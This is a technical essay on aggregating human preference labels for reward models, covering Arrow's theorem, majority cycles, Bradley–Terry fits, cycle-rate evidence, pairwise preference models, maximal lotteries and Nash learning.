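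The test doesn't detect majority cycles. Condorcet's profile has a cycle, but its sum is exactly 2, so it passes. Shares of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.55 for A over C produce the majority ranking A, B, C with no cycle, but they fail the test because the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 2.25. No group of consistent annotators who all labelled every pair could have produced these shares.

Chance is one of several possible explanations for a sum outside the range when each pair has only a few labels. With one label per pair, for example, the sum is 3 whenever the labels happen to follow the cycle.

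Errors can also push the sum of the shares preferring A to B, B to C and C to A above 2, but only if they are more common on some pairs than on others. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, errors move the expected sum closer to 1.5. With a quarter of labels wrong, for example, the expected sum for Condorcet's profile falls from 2 to 1.75. But if everyone ranks the responses A, B, C and annotators make mistakes only when comparing A with C, getting a tenth of those labels wrong, the expected sum is 2.1.

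Context can also make a single annotator's preferences cyclic. An annotator may care about warmth when one of the two drafts is cold, and about clarity when one of them is confusing. Such a person could reliably prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and collecting more labels wouldn't remove the cycle.

Finally, different people may have labelled different pairs. Suppose Condorcet's voters 1 and 3 label A against B, voters 1 and 2 label B against C, and voters 2 and 3 label C against A. All six labels follow the cycle and the sum is 3, even though each voter has a strict order. Unless developers control who labels which pairs, they can't conclude from a high sum that any annotator was inconsistent.

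### One label per pair

Many data sets have only one label for each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of MultiPref's four labels at random to imitate typical practice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains why reward models work well in practice despite failing standard axioms from voting theory.

Theorem 3.3 of the paper assumes that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. The theorem states that a Bradley–Terry fit then has two properties that it lacks in general. If the labels form a strict ranking, the scores follow that ranking. If one response wins all its comparisons, making it the Condorcet winner, it gets the highest score.

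The proof uses the fact that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins when every pair has equally many labels. If each pair has one label, a Condorcet winner among n responses has n − 1 wins and every other response has at most n − 2, so the fit ranks the Condorcet winner first. This can fail when several annotators label each pair, because a response can narrowly lose to the Condorcet winner and still collect more wins in total.

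Arrow's unanimity condition means little for annotators' labels. When each pair of responses has only one label, every result is unanimous, so a fitted reward model would have to agree with every label to meet the condition. If three labels form a cycle, the model gives the three responses equal scores, which agree with none of the labels.

Xiao and colleagues then extend the idea to data with several labels per pair. Their modified loss uses only the majority's choice on each pair, which makes the fit follow the Copeland rule. Theorem 3.4 lists four properties that follow when every annotator ranks all the responses:

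- A response that everybody prefers to another ranks above it.
- A response that more than half of annotators put first ranks first.
- If the majorities form a strict ranking, the scores follow it.
- A Condorcet winner ranks first.

The printed proof of unanimity shows only that the worse response never ranks above the better one. In fact, the better response always ranks strictly higher, because it also wins the contest between the two. This does not avoid Arrow's theorem, since the Copeland rule violates IIA.

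### Every pair, and no finite scores

The results require a label on every pair of responses, which means 36 comparisons for nine responses. If some pairs are missing, a response may have few wins only because it appeared in few comparisons. Xiao and colleagues point to OpenAI's InstructGPT project, in which an annotator ranked four to nine responses. Such a ranking covers every pair, but if one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels can't form a cycle. The theorem then implies only that the reward model will reproduce that person's ranking.

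A response that wins all n − 1 of its comparisons has no best finite score, and neither does a response that everyone ranks first. With one label per pair, the best scores are finite only if some cycle passes through all the responses. The loss therefore has no minimum when there is a Condorcet winner or a strict ranking, which are the cases Theorem 3.3 covers.

As before, a small penalty on large scores solves this without changing the ranking, but the penalty then determines the size of the gaps. Suppose the labels rank three responses A, B, C, and the penalty added to the total loss is λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. The gap between A and B is 1.76 when λ is 0.1 and 3.39 when λ is 0.01. The modified loss has the same problem whenever there is a Condorcet winner, even one with narrow majorities, because it treats a 51 per cent majority as unanimous. With the original labels, a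 51 per cent share would give a gap of only 0.04 between two responses.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a standard for how often a chatbot should give each response. They divide annotators into groups whose preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, find the response probabilities that match each group's model, and average them in proportion to group size. Bradley–Terry training doesn't always meet this standard. Different valid divisions can also give different answers, although the paper claims they always give the same one. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. As a single group, they split evenly on every pair, so each response gets a probability of one third. If each annotator is a separate group, A and C get one half each and B gets zero. The proof assumes that a group's probabilities are the average of its members' probabilities, which is false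 in this example.

### Whose majority is it?

When each pair gets only one label, a single annotator's choice counts as the majority view. Suppose 60 per cent of a population prefers A to each of the other responses, and a different randomly chosen person labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons 36 per cent of the time if there are three responses, but wins all eight only 1.7 per cent of the time if there are nine. Theorem 3.3 guarantees that the scores respect a Condorcet winner in the labels, but the population's Condorcet winner will often not be a Condorcet winner in the labels.

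If one annotator labels every pair for a prompt, that person alone decides the ranking for that prompt, and another annotator may decide the next one. This is far from majority rule, but no annotator is a dictator in Arrow's sense, because none controls the whole data set.

A reward model also shares its weights across prompts, which undermines the assumption of one label per pair. In the earlier example, two of the five annotators ranked the three draft emails R, G, B and three ranked them B, R, G. If each annotator instead labels all three pairs for one of five almost identical prompts, with almost identical drafts, every pair has exactly one label, as Xiao and colleagues require. But a network that doesn't distinguish between the prompts will pool the labels and score R highest, although three of the five annotators prefer B to both other drafts. The theorem therefore can't explain the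 success of reward models that generalise from one prompt to another. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", a side effect of the cost of collecting more labels.

### Whom the annotators speak for

Voting theory assumes that voters express their own preferences and have a right to influence the result. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play, only one of which fits this assumption well.

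Annotators may apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences". They wrote the annotators' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. When selecting annotators, they set a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement with their own judgments. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that agreement with OpenAI's researchers was one of the four selection criteria. In this role, annotators who disagree with the developer are wrong. The developer is meant to be a dictator in Arrow's sense, so there is no reason to impose his non-dictatorship condition.

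Annotators may instead provide evidence, such as evidence about whether an answer is true. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category because it let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter annotators by agreement. If the aim is to find a correct answer, disagreement is partly noise, and there is little reason to insist on IIA. If A easily beats C and B loses to C, for example, those results are evidence that A is better than B, and a good estimate should use them.

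Annotators' labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. The developer then wants to measure the share of annotators who give each answer. Coyne recommends keeping that share as a fraction for this purpose, whereas Xiao and colleagues' proposed modified loss would replace it with a yes or no.

In the third role, annotators have authority to decide how the chatbot should behave, like a small legislature. According to Coyne, this requires that the annotators be a random or representative sample of the population and that the developer agree to accept their decisions. Arrow's conditions then serve as requirements for a fair procedure, as they do in voting theory. The group of about 115 people who labelled Anthropic's data would have a weak claim to such authority.

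Developers often leave annotators' role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that this leaves open whether they should apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Coyne suggests splitting the task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. A developer could then treat factual accuracy as an estimation problem, where a cycle probably indicates an error, and tone as a matter for a vote, where a cycle may accurately reflect what people want.

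## How often pooled preferences cycle

Arrow's theorem shows that cyclic profiles exist, but not how many there are or whether real annotators produce them. How often cycles occur depends on the number of people and responses, and on how people's rankings relate to each other.

### Counting cyclic profiles

Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 ways without ties. For majorities to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each annotator must agree with two of these preferences and reject the third, and no two annotators can reject the same one. Their rankings must therefore be Condorcet's (ABC, BCA and CAB), which can be assigned to three people in 6 ways. The reverse cycle adds another 6, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent, produce a majority cycle.

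This percentage is a probability only if every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that voting theorists call impartial culture. Under this assumption, the chance of a cycle rises to 6.9 per cent with five annotators and approaches a limit of 8.8 per cent as their number grows. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) derives the limiting chance of a Condorcet winner for any number of alternatives. For four alternatives, its formula implies about a 17.5 per cent chance of no Condorcet winner.

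When everyone in a large group ranks at random, any cycles have tiny majorities. The population is evenly split on every pair, so a sample of 1,000 people will typically give a pooled share within about 1.6 percentage points of one half. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that cycles are even more likely among nearly tied elections. With three alternatives and almost perfect ties, the eight possible combinations of pairwise winners are about equally likely. Two of them are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is about 25 per cent.

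Liu and colleagues describe a population by the proportions of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses. When they sample these proportions uniformly, about 6 per cent of the populations have cyclic majorities. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact value, 1/16. This is a share of possible populations, so it measures something different from the 5.6 per cent above, which is a share of possible three-person panels.

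Neither figure is an estimate for real annotators, because there is no reason to think all rankings or all mixes are equally common. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls impartial culture highly unrealistic and cites an argument by Michel Regenwetter and others that this assumption makes Condorcet winners look much rarer than they are.

### More responses, not more annotators

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 2.2 says that if at least three annotators rank n responses at random, then

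P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The proof divides the responses into separate sets of three. With three annotators, each set has a 17/18 chance of containing no cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that none of them contains one is 17/18 raised to the power n/3, rounded down. This guarantees a cycle at least 15 per cent of the time for 9 responses, 43 per cent for 30 and 99 per cent for 300. The true chances are higher, because the proof ignores all the other sets of three. With four annotators, three responses can't form a strict cycle, so the proof uses sets of four, each of which has only a 1 in 2,304 chance of forming one.

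Under the theorem, the chance of a cycle tends to 1 as the number of responses grows, even with only three annotators. Adding annotators alone does not make a cycle certain. With three responses, the chance never rises above 8.8 per cent, however many annotators there are.

The theorem also concerns only whether at least one cycle exists among the responses. With three annotators ranking at random, an average of 1/18 of triples are cyclic, however many responses there are. Among 300 responses, that is about 250,000 of 4.5 million triples, and the other 94 per cent are consistent. The chance of having a Condorcet winner also falls much more slowly than the chance of having no cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that, with three annotators and n responses, the chance of having a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many responses.

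### A population with a perfect reward score

Theorem 2.3 drops the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Each response now has a positive weight λ, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. Liu and colleagues call this the Luce model. They prove that the chance of at least one cycle still tends to 1 as responses are added, if the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds.

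This result seems to show that reward scores fail even when some responses are better than others. But consider how often an annotator in this model ranks A above B. Follow the ranking down until one of the two appears. Whatever else remains at that point, the odds that it is A rather than B are λ(A) to λ(B). The pooled share in the whole population is therefore

share(A over B) = λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B))

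Setting r = ln λ turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Every cycle sum is zero, and one reward score reproduces every pooled share exactly. Liu and colleagues' formula for the probability of a ranking is the same as that of the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists, although they warn against confusing the two models.

The cycles in Theorem 2.3 therefore come from asking only a few people. Suppose responses A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Then two thirds of the population prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and 80 per cent prefer A to C. The table compares the chance of a majority cycle under these weights with the chance when all the weights are equal.

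| Annotators | Equal weights | Weights 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| 101 | 8.7% | under 0.1% |

When the weights differ, adding annotators makes a cycle less likely and weakens the theorem's guarantee, and the preferences of the whole population contain no cycle. If the weights differ by at most a factor of four, the proof gives each triple at least a 1 in 96^m chance of cycling with m annotators, or about 1 in 8 billion with five.

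Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately. Their theorem supports this only if "human preferences" means the majority preferences of a small panel. If the developer wants to represent the population from which the panel was sampled, the scores r = ln λ are correct and the panel's cycle is due to chance in who was sampled.

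### Preferences that cannot cycle

A population can also have a real cycle, as Condorcet's does, but only if its rankings are varied enough. Suppose more than half of the annotators prefer A to B, more than half prefer B to C, and more than half prefer C to A. Any two majorities overlap, so at least one annotator prefers both A to B and B to C, and ranks the responses A, B, C. For the same reason, at least one ranks them B, C, A and at least one ranks them C, A, B. Across these three rankings, each response comes first once, second once and last once.

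Three responses can't form a cycle if everyone agrees that a particular one is not the best, or not the worst, or not in the middle. This is Amartya Sen's condition of value restriction, from 1966. Different sets of three can satisfy it in different ways. Two camps with opposite rankings therefore can't produce a cycle.

The best-known case is single-peaked preferences, which Duncan Black studied in 1948. Suppose three drafts of the student's email differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a draft less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. No annotator then ranks the medium draft last. With more drafts and an odd number of annotators, the favourite of the annotator with the median ideal beats every other draft.

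A response that nobody ranks in the middle has the same effect. Suppose the student asks for a false excuse, and the chatbot writes two excuses and one refusal. Annotators who object to lying put the refusal first, and the others put it last. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a general condition of this kind, called group separability, along with single-peakedness.

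Large groups rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, since somebody will hold almost any ranking. But a few exceptions do no harm, because two people with opposite rankings cancel out in every pairwise vote. Assume that nobody's ranking has ties, and let

x = number ranking A, B, C − number ranking C, B, A

y = number ranking B, C, A − number ranking A, C, B

z = number ranking C, A, B − number ranking B, A, C

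Then the margin for A over B is x + z − y, the margin for B over C is x + y − z, and the margin for C over A is y + z − x. These margins can all be positive only if x, y and z are all positive, and the reverse cycle requires x, y and z to all be negative. If B is the medium draft, a cycle is impossible when the ranking B, C, A is more common than A, C, B, and the ranking B, A, C is more common than C, A, B. Some people can therefore rank the medium draft last without creating a cycle, provided that each such ranking is less common than its reverse, which puts the medium draft first.

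Responses are most likely to meet these conditions when they differ mainly in one respect, such as length, formality or willingness to comply with a request. Two chatbot drafts usually differ in several respects. If annotators weigh warmth, clarity and detail differently, each of three drafts may be some annotator's least favourite, which makes a cycle possible but not necessarily likely.

### Cycles in elections

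Voters also care about several things at once, yet majority cycles are very rare in large electorates. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) examined surveys of about 1,700 respondents each, from 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings into rankings. Majorities were cyclic in five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates (0.06 per cent).

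Only the 2011 Peruvian presidential election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. To estimate sampling error, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. About 74 per cent of the Peruvian samples had no cycle, and weighting the survey to correct for under-represented voters removed the original cycle. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples produced a cycle that left the election without a Condorcet winner.

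Single-peakedness explains part of this result, though most of the elections were not one-dimensional. Factor analysis found three dimensions in 49 per cent of them and two in another 34 per cent. Barbaro and Kurella find that respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from their own left–right position and were less likely to rank a centrist party last than the parties on either side of it.

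The 2017 Dutch election shows how this can prevent a cycle even when the votes are close. In the survey, the centrist D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If both results were reversed and D66 still beat GroenLinks, there would be a cycle. But only 50 of the 938 respondents held the one strict ranking that counts towards both reversals, with GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third. Barbaro and Kurella argue that to reverse both results, a new sample would need to add 16 people with that ranking and nobody else. This illustration is rough, because resampling also removes people, but it explains why two narrow majorities may be unlikely to flip together.

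Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analysed more than 10,000 of its non-political polls and found cycles in 17 per cent of those with at least 10 votes and 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100. Cycles also become more likely as the number of alternatives grows. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* reports a simulation by Brandt and Seedig of 15 voters who prefer alternatives close to their own position on several issues. A Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three alternatives and 59 per cent of the time with 50. Feedback from a few annotators on many sampled responses is closer to these cases than to a national election.

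### Cycles in judgements of images, sushi and films

The measurement closest to reward modelling comes from a study of image generators. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare posters, logos and other designs from four generators. For each of nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, five designers ranked the four outputs for each of 80 prompts. The researchers also drew random groups of four items and five people from three older data sets, so that cycle rates could be compared across the data sets.

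| Data | Share of cases with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Graphic design (TASTE, all nine criteria) | 11.7% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| AI-generated images (HPSv2, four best generators) | 6.0% |

Each case contains four triples, and if there is any cycle, one or two of them are cyclic. The TASTE figure therefore corresponds to between 3 and 6 per cent of triples. The film data are ratings from 1 to 5, so some of those cycles may come from how ties were converted into strict rankings.

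Rates for the nine design criteria ranged from 6 to 15 per cent, but they are imprecise because each is based on only 80 prompts. The highest rate, 12 prompts out of 80, is compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 24 per cent. Only four criteria had significantly fewer cycles than random rankings would produce. All the prompts for a criterion went to the same five designers, so the results describe two small panels better than they describe designers in general.

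The majorities were also narrow. On average, 72 to 77 per cent of a panel agreed on the better of two designs, depending on the criterion. If all five members had ranked the designs at random, the average would have been 69 per cent. (The paper's table gives this figure as 62.5 per cent, but that is the chance of a 3 to 2 split.) A 3 to 2 vote is weak evidence of which design most designers would prefer, so many of these cycles could disappear in a larger panel. In the example with weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of five produced a cycle 2.1 per cent of the time although the population had none.

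The low cycle rates that Zhu and colleagues found don't rule out factions among the designers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that they do, because factions would push the rate above that of random rankings. But if a panel of five consists of two factions, each with a single ranking, one faction has at least three members, so its ranking becomes the majority ranking and there are no cycles. Low cycle rates are therefore consistent with either a weak shared taste or two camps that want opposite things.

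### No measured rate for chatbot responses

No one has a good measurement of how often majority preferences cycle in the data that developers use to train reward models. Most of these data sets are unsuitable for measuring this. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for example, has three to five annotators per prompt but only two responses, too few to form a cycle, and its developers removed samples on which annotators strongly disagreed.

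Some reported preference cycles do not come from pooling different people's preferences. The "cyclic" test data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) come from GPT-4's separate UltraFeedback scores for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. The researchers searched for sets of responses in which A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and so on back to A. They kept between 216 and 363 examples in each of four data sets. These examples are useful for testing whether a model can represent cyclic preferences, but they involve no disagreement among people, and the search was designed to find cycles.

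Gordienko and colleagues treat measures of performance as the voters and language models as the alternatives. On a benchmark's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The researchers searched many combinations of models and metrics in each of 57 subjects and found at least one such cycle in 51 of them. The share of combinations that are cyclic could be lower.

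A single language model can also be inconsistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models the same comparisons repeatedly, varying the wording and the order of the options. In nearly all cases, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than sampling noise could explain. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B usually picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Such inconsistency matters to developers who use language models as annotators, but it isn't evidence of cycles among people.

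Measuring how often people's pooled preferences cycle would require several annotators to judge the same three or more responses to each prompt. The Habermas Machine rankings meet this requirement, but with panels of five, much of the result would still be due to chance, since it takes a few hundred annotators to distinguish a 55 per cent majority from an even split.

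## Aggregation methods that leave a cycle in place

Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer response A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 65 per cent prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels for each pair gives B and C the same score and puts A 0.20 below them. These scores reverse the majority preference for A over B and don't show the one for B over C. A developer who wants to keep this information has to drop part of Arrow's setting, such as the requirement for a ranking, the requirement for a single group preference, or the restriction that annotators supply only rankings.

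### Models that score pairs

The most direct way to keep a cycle is to predict, for each pair of responses, the share of annotators who prefer one to the other. A network can take both responses as input and output the probability that an annotator prefers the first. This gives up transitivity, because the network's preferences across different pairs can form a cycle. If it predicts the shares accurately, its preferences match those of pairwise majority, which meets Arrow's other four conditions. The drawback is that comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 evaluations, while scoring each response separately takes ten.

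The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reads each response only once. It turns the response into a list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers, v₁ and v₂, the log-odds for A over B are

s(A, B) = v₂(A) × v₁(B) − v₁(A) × v₂(B)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. If we draw each response as an arrow from the origin to (v₁, v₂), A beats B whenever A's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from B's. Three arrows a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle. If each arrow is about 0.89 long, the shares are two thirds, as in Condorcet's example. For longer lists, the model adds up several such terms. Lists of 2k numbers can reproduce any table of log-odds for k responses.

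*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that with two numbers per response, no response can beat every member of a cycle. If a fourth response, D, beats A, B and C, their arrows must all lie within the half turn clockwise from D's. Within a half turn, the arrow furthest anticlockwise beats the others, so A, B and C can't form a cycle. Four numbers per response are enough for this case. But for lists of any fixed length, some more complicated cyclic pattern can't be represented together with a response that beats everything in it.

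Their own model adds an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic term:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

The lists in the cyclic term always have length 1, which limits the term's size, so a high enough reward lets D beat the others however they compare with one another. The separate reward doesn't remove the limit altogether because, as Huang and colleagues note, the combined model is itself a general preference model with slightly more numbers in each list, so their theorem applies to it too. Adding the reward guarantees that the model can place D above a cycle only if the cyclic term can represent that cycle.

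The split into two parts is unique if the cyclic part must average to zero over all opponents. For three equally weighted responses, the cyclic part is then a third of the cycle sum at each step, as in the least-squares method described earlier. In the opening example the cycle sum is 1.23, so the cyclic part adds 0.41 to each step. In the remaining rewards, B and C are almost level and A is about 0.21 below them. Trained models don't separate the parts so cleanly. In one, the lists averaged (0.13, −0.51) instead of zero, which suggests that the cyclic part had also learned some of the ranking.

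Huang and colleagues tested the models on sets of four responses, built from UltraFeedback's scores, in which three responses formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50 to 75 per cent, which is what a model gets by recognising the dominant response and guessing on the other three pairs. It then rose towards 100 per cent as the models learned the cycle. The combined model reached 75 per cent sooner than a general preference model with four numbers, and was more accurate in the end. A general preference model with only two numbers failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the half-turn argument.

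They also trained the models on a standard preference data set and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the good answers from a set. The table shows average accuracy.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best general preference model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

These gains of about one point are not evidence of cycles, because the benchmark marks certain answers as correct and a single score could rank those first. Huang and colleagues stress the result on questions with several correct answers, where the combined Llama model scored 74.51 per cent and the best of the others 73.53. All the printed scores in this category are multiples of 0.98 points, which implies 102 questions, so the difference is one question.

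### Choosing a response by lottery

Choosing the chatbot's response from a table of pairwise shares requires a further rule. Germain Kreweras introduced one such rule, maximal lotteries, in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed it. It gives each response a probability instead of returning a ranking as Arrow's rules do. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each choose a response, at random if they like, and a randomly drawn annotator picks the better one. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that lets a player win at least half the time, on average, whatever the opponent does.

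Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, plays the same game between two chatbots, with a pairwise preference model as the judge. It looks for the chatbot π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

For the opening example, the table shows how often the response on the left wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
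|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A chatbot that always answers A loses 65 per cent of the time to one that always answers C. Similarly, B usually loses to A, and C to B. To avoid such a weakness, a chatbot that mixes the three responses at random must break even on average against each of them. Against A, response B loses by a margin (win rate minus loss rate) of 0.10 and C wins by 0.30, so B must be three times as likely as C. Against B, response A wins by 0.10 and C loses by 0.20, so A must be twice as likely as C. The probabilities are therefore 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. This mixture also breaks even against C, because A's expected loss of 0.10 cancels B's expected gain of 0.10.

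This rule violates IIA when the group compares single responses but satisfies it when the group compares whole lotteries. If C were unavailable, the chatbot would always answer A, but with C available it answers B more often than A, so the odds between A and B depend on C. The group can compare two lotteries by asking which one more often produces the preferred response, and this comparison uses only the shares for responses that appear in those lotteries. It isn't transitive, because "always A" beats "always B", which beats "always C", which beats "always A". But at least one lottery is always unbeaten. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Brandl and Brandt that no other probabilistic rule meets the key parts of Arrow's conditions in a stochastic setting.

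Maximal lotteries also handle exact duplicates better than Bradley–Terry scores do. If annotators judge a paraphrase of C exactly as they judge C, the two versions share C's probability and the other responses keep theirs. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can still affect the lottery. For example, if the paraphrase beats C by even the narrowest majority, it takes all of C's probability.

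### A cycle below the winner

Nash learning can choose the same response every time even when preferences contain a cycle. In an example by Liu and colleagues, A beats B with 51 per cent, B beats C with 51 per cent and C beats A with 54 per cent, while a fourth response, D, beats A, B and C with 53, 52 and 51 per cent. No reward score can match all six majorities, but Nash learning always chooses D because D is the Condorcet winner and any other response would lose to it.

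Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example of the draft emails, Nash learning would therefore choose B, which a majority preferred to each of the other drafts, although the Bradley–Terry fit at first ranked R highest. If there is no Condorcet winner, the lottery uses only responses from a top set, whose members all beat every response outside it, and it may leave some members out. In another of their examples, four responses form a cycle and one of them gets a probability of zero, although it beats one of the others by two to one.

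### Variety and minority preferences

Liu and colleagues describe the random choice as a way of preserving minority preferences. This is too generous. If 51 per cent of annotators have the same favourite, the chatbot always gives that response, and the other 49 per cent have no effect. When the lottery does mix responses, the probabilities needn't match the size of the groups that want them. Consider three groups with Condorcet's rankings:

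| Group | Ranking | How often the chatbot gives the group's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | A, B, C | 20% |
| 45% | B, C, A | 70% |
| 40% | C, A, B | 10% |

Here A still beats B with 55 per cent and B still beats C with 60 per cent, but C now beats A with 85 per cent. C's probability falls from 1/6 to 1/10 even though C has gained support. C's larger win over A makes A a riskier answer, which raises the probability of B, and B beats C.

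A random dictatorship picks one annotator at random for each question and returns that person's favourite, so each option appears in exact proportion to the size of the group that favours it. In this example, A, B and C would appear 15, 45 and 40 per cent of the time. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under such a rule. They also prove that the rule can lose almost all the achievable average utility when a few people care a great deal and the majority weakly prefers the opposite.

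Neither lottery depends on who is asking, so answers vary across users without being matched to their preferences. Someone who wants answer C from the Nash-trained chatbot in the table would need ten attempts on average to get it, and would get C no more often than someone who dislikes it.

Real training also adds a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, whereas the results of Liu and colleagues describe the limit in which the penalty vanishes. With a penalty of strength τ, the solution is

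new probability ∝ old probability × e^(w/τ)

where w is how often the response beats the chatbot's own answers. In the example with the Condorcet winner D, if all four responses start out equally likely, D ends up with a probability of 29 per cent when τ is 0.1 and 65 per cent when τ is 0.01. The chatbot therefore gives varied answers even though the game without a penalty has a single solution. Much of this variety comes from its starting point.

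Developers can't list every possible response and solve the game exactly, so they rely on self-play. Each round of training raises the probability of responses that beat the chatbot's current answers. On a cycle, a chatbot that mostly answers A can learn to answer C, then B, then A again. Huang and colleagues' convergence theorem applies to the average of the chatbots from all the rounds, but their experiments evaluate the chatbot from a single round, usually the third. By that round, a chatbot trained with their combined preference model had a win rate of 46.8 per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9 per cent for one trained with a Bradley–Terry model. Their method also changed the training schedule, and a GPT model judged the answers. The result is a reason to take pairwise training seriously, but it doesn't show that the chatbot learned the right mixture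 on any cycle.

### Separate rewards postpone the choice

Developers can also avoid pooling the labels. If each of Condorcet's three annotators gets a separate reward model, each model can be consistent. There is no group preference yet for Arrow's theorem to constrain.

Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group annotators by demographic data or similar labels and fit a reward model to each group. Fitting a separate model to each person takes more comparisons than most people provide, so some methods represent each person by a few weights on shared reward functions. A handful of comparisons may then be enough to estimate a new user's weights.

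Somebody still has to decide which reward model the chatbot should follow when it answers. Halpern and colleagues list options including showing several answers, writing a consensus answer, following the user's stated preference, and drawing one of the reward models at random. Following the user's preference works well for the tone of an email about a late assignment, since each student can get a different tone. It doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write a false excuse, because the professor has an interest in that too. Writing a consensus answer requires aggregating preferences again, and a random draw still doesn't depend on who is asking.

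*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) makes this second stage explicit. A language model writes several candidate answers, a "jury" of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The jurors rank every answer on a fixed list, just as Arrow's voters do, so his theorem applies directly. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because near-copies of an answer don't change the result, although it violates IIA.

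The experiment used juries of 30 simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with hand-written assumptions about how much each period valued care, equality, authority and other moral concerns. The juries answered three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Juries from a single century picked the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but juries mixing all three centuries did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, plurality and instant runoff most often chose one answer, while Borda and Copeland most often chose another. The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn, even under a single rule. Instant runoff's most frequent winner on the gender equality question won with only 67 per cent of the mixed juries.

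Whoever selects the jury, the candidate answers and the voting rule therefore gains the power to decide. Outsiders can at least inspect these choices, which is harder when they are buried in a training loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar point about the weights a developer gives to different people, but they leave open the governance question of who should set them. Ordinary training already sets such weights through the choice of annotators.

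### Adding up strengths of preference

In Arrow's theorem, voters report only a ranking. If they could instead report how much they value each response, on a scale that means the same for everybody, a developer could rank responses by their average value. This ranking is transitive because averages are numbers. It also respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares A with B using only how much people value A and B. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, which uses more information than rankings.

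For example, give Condorcet's voters these values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
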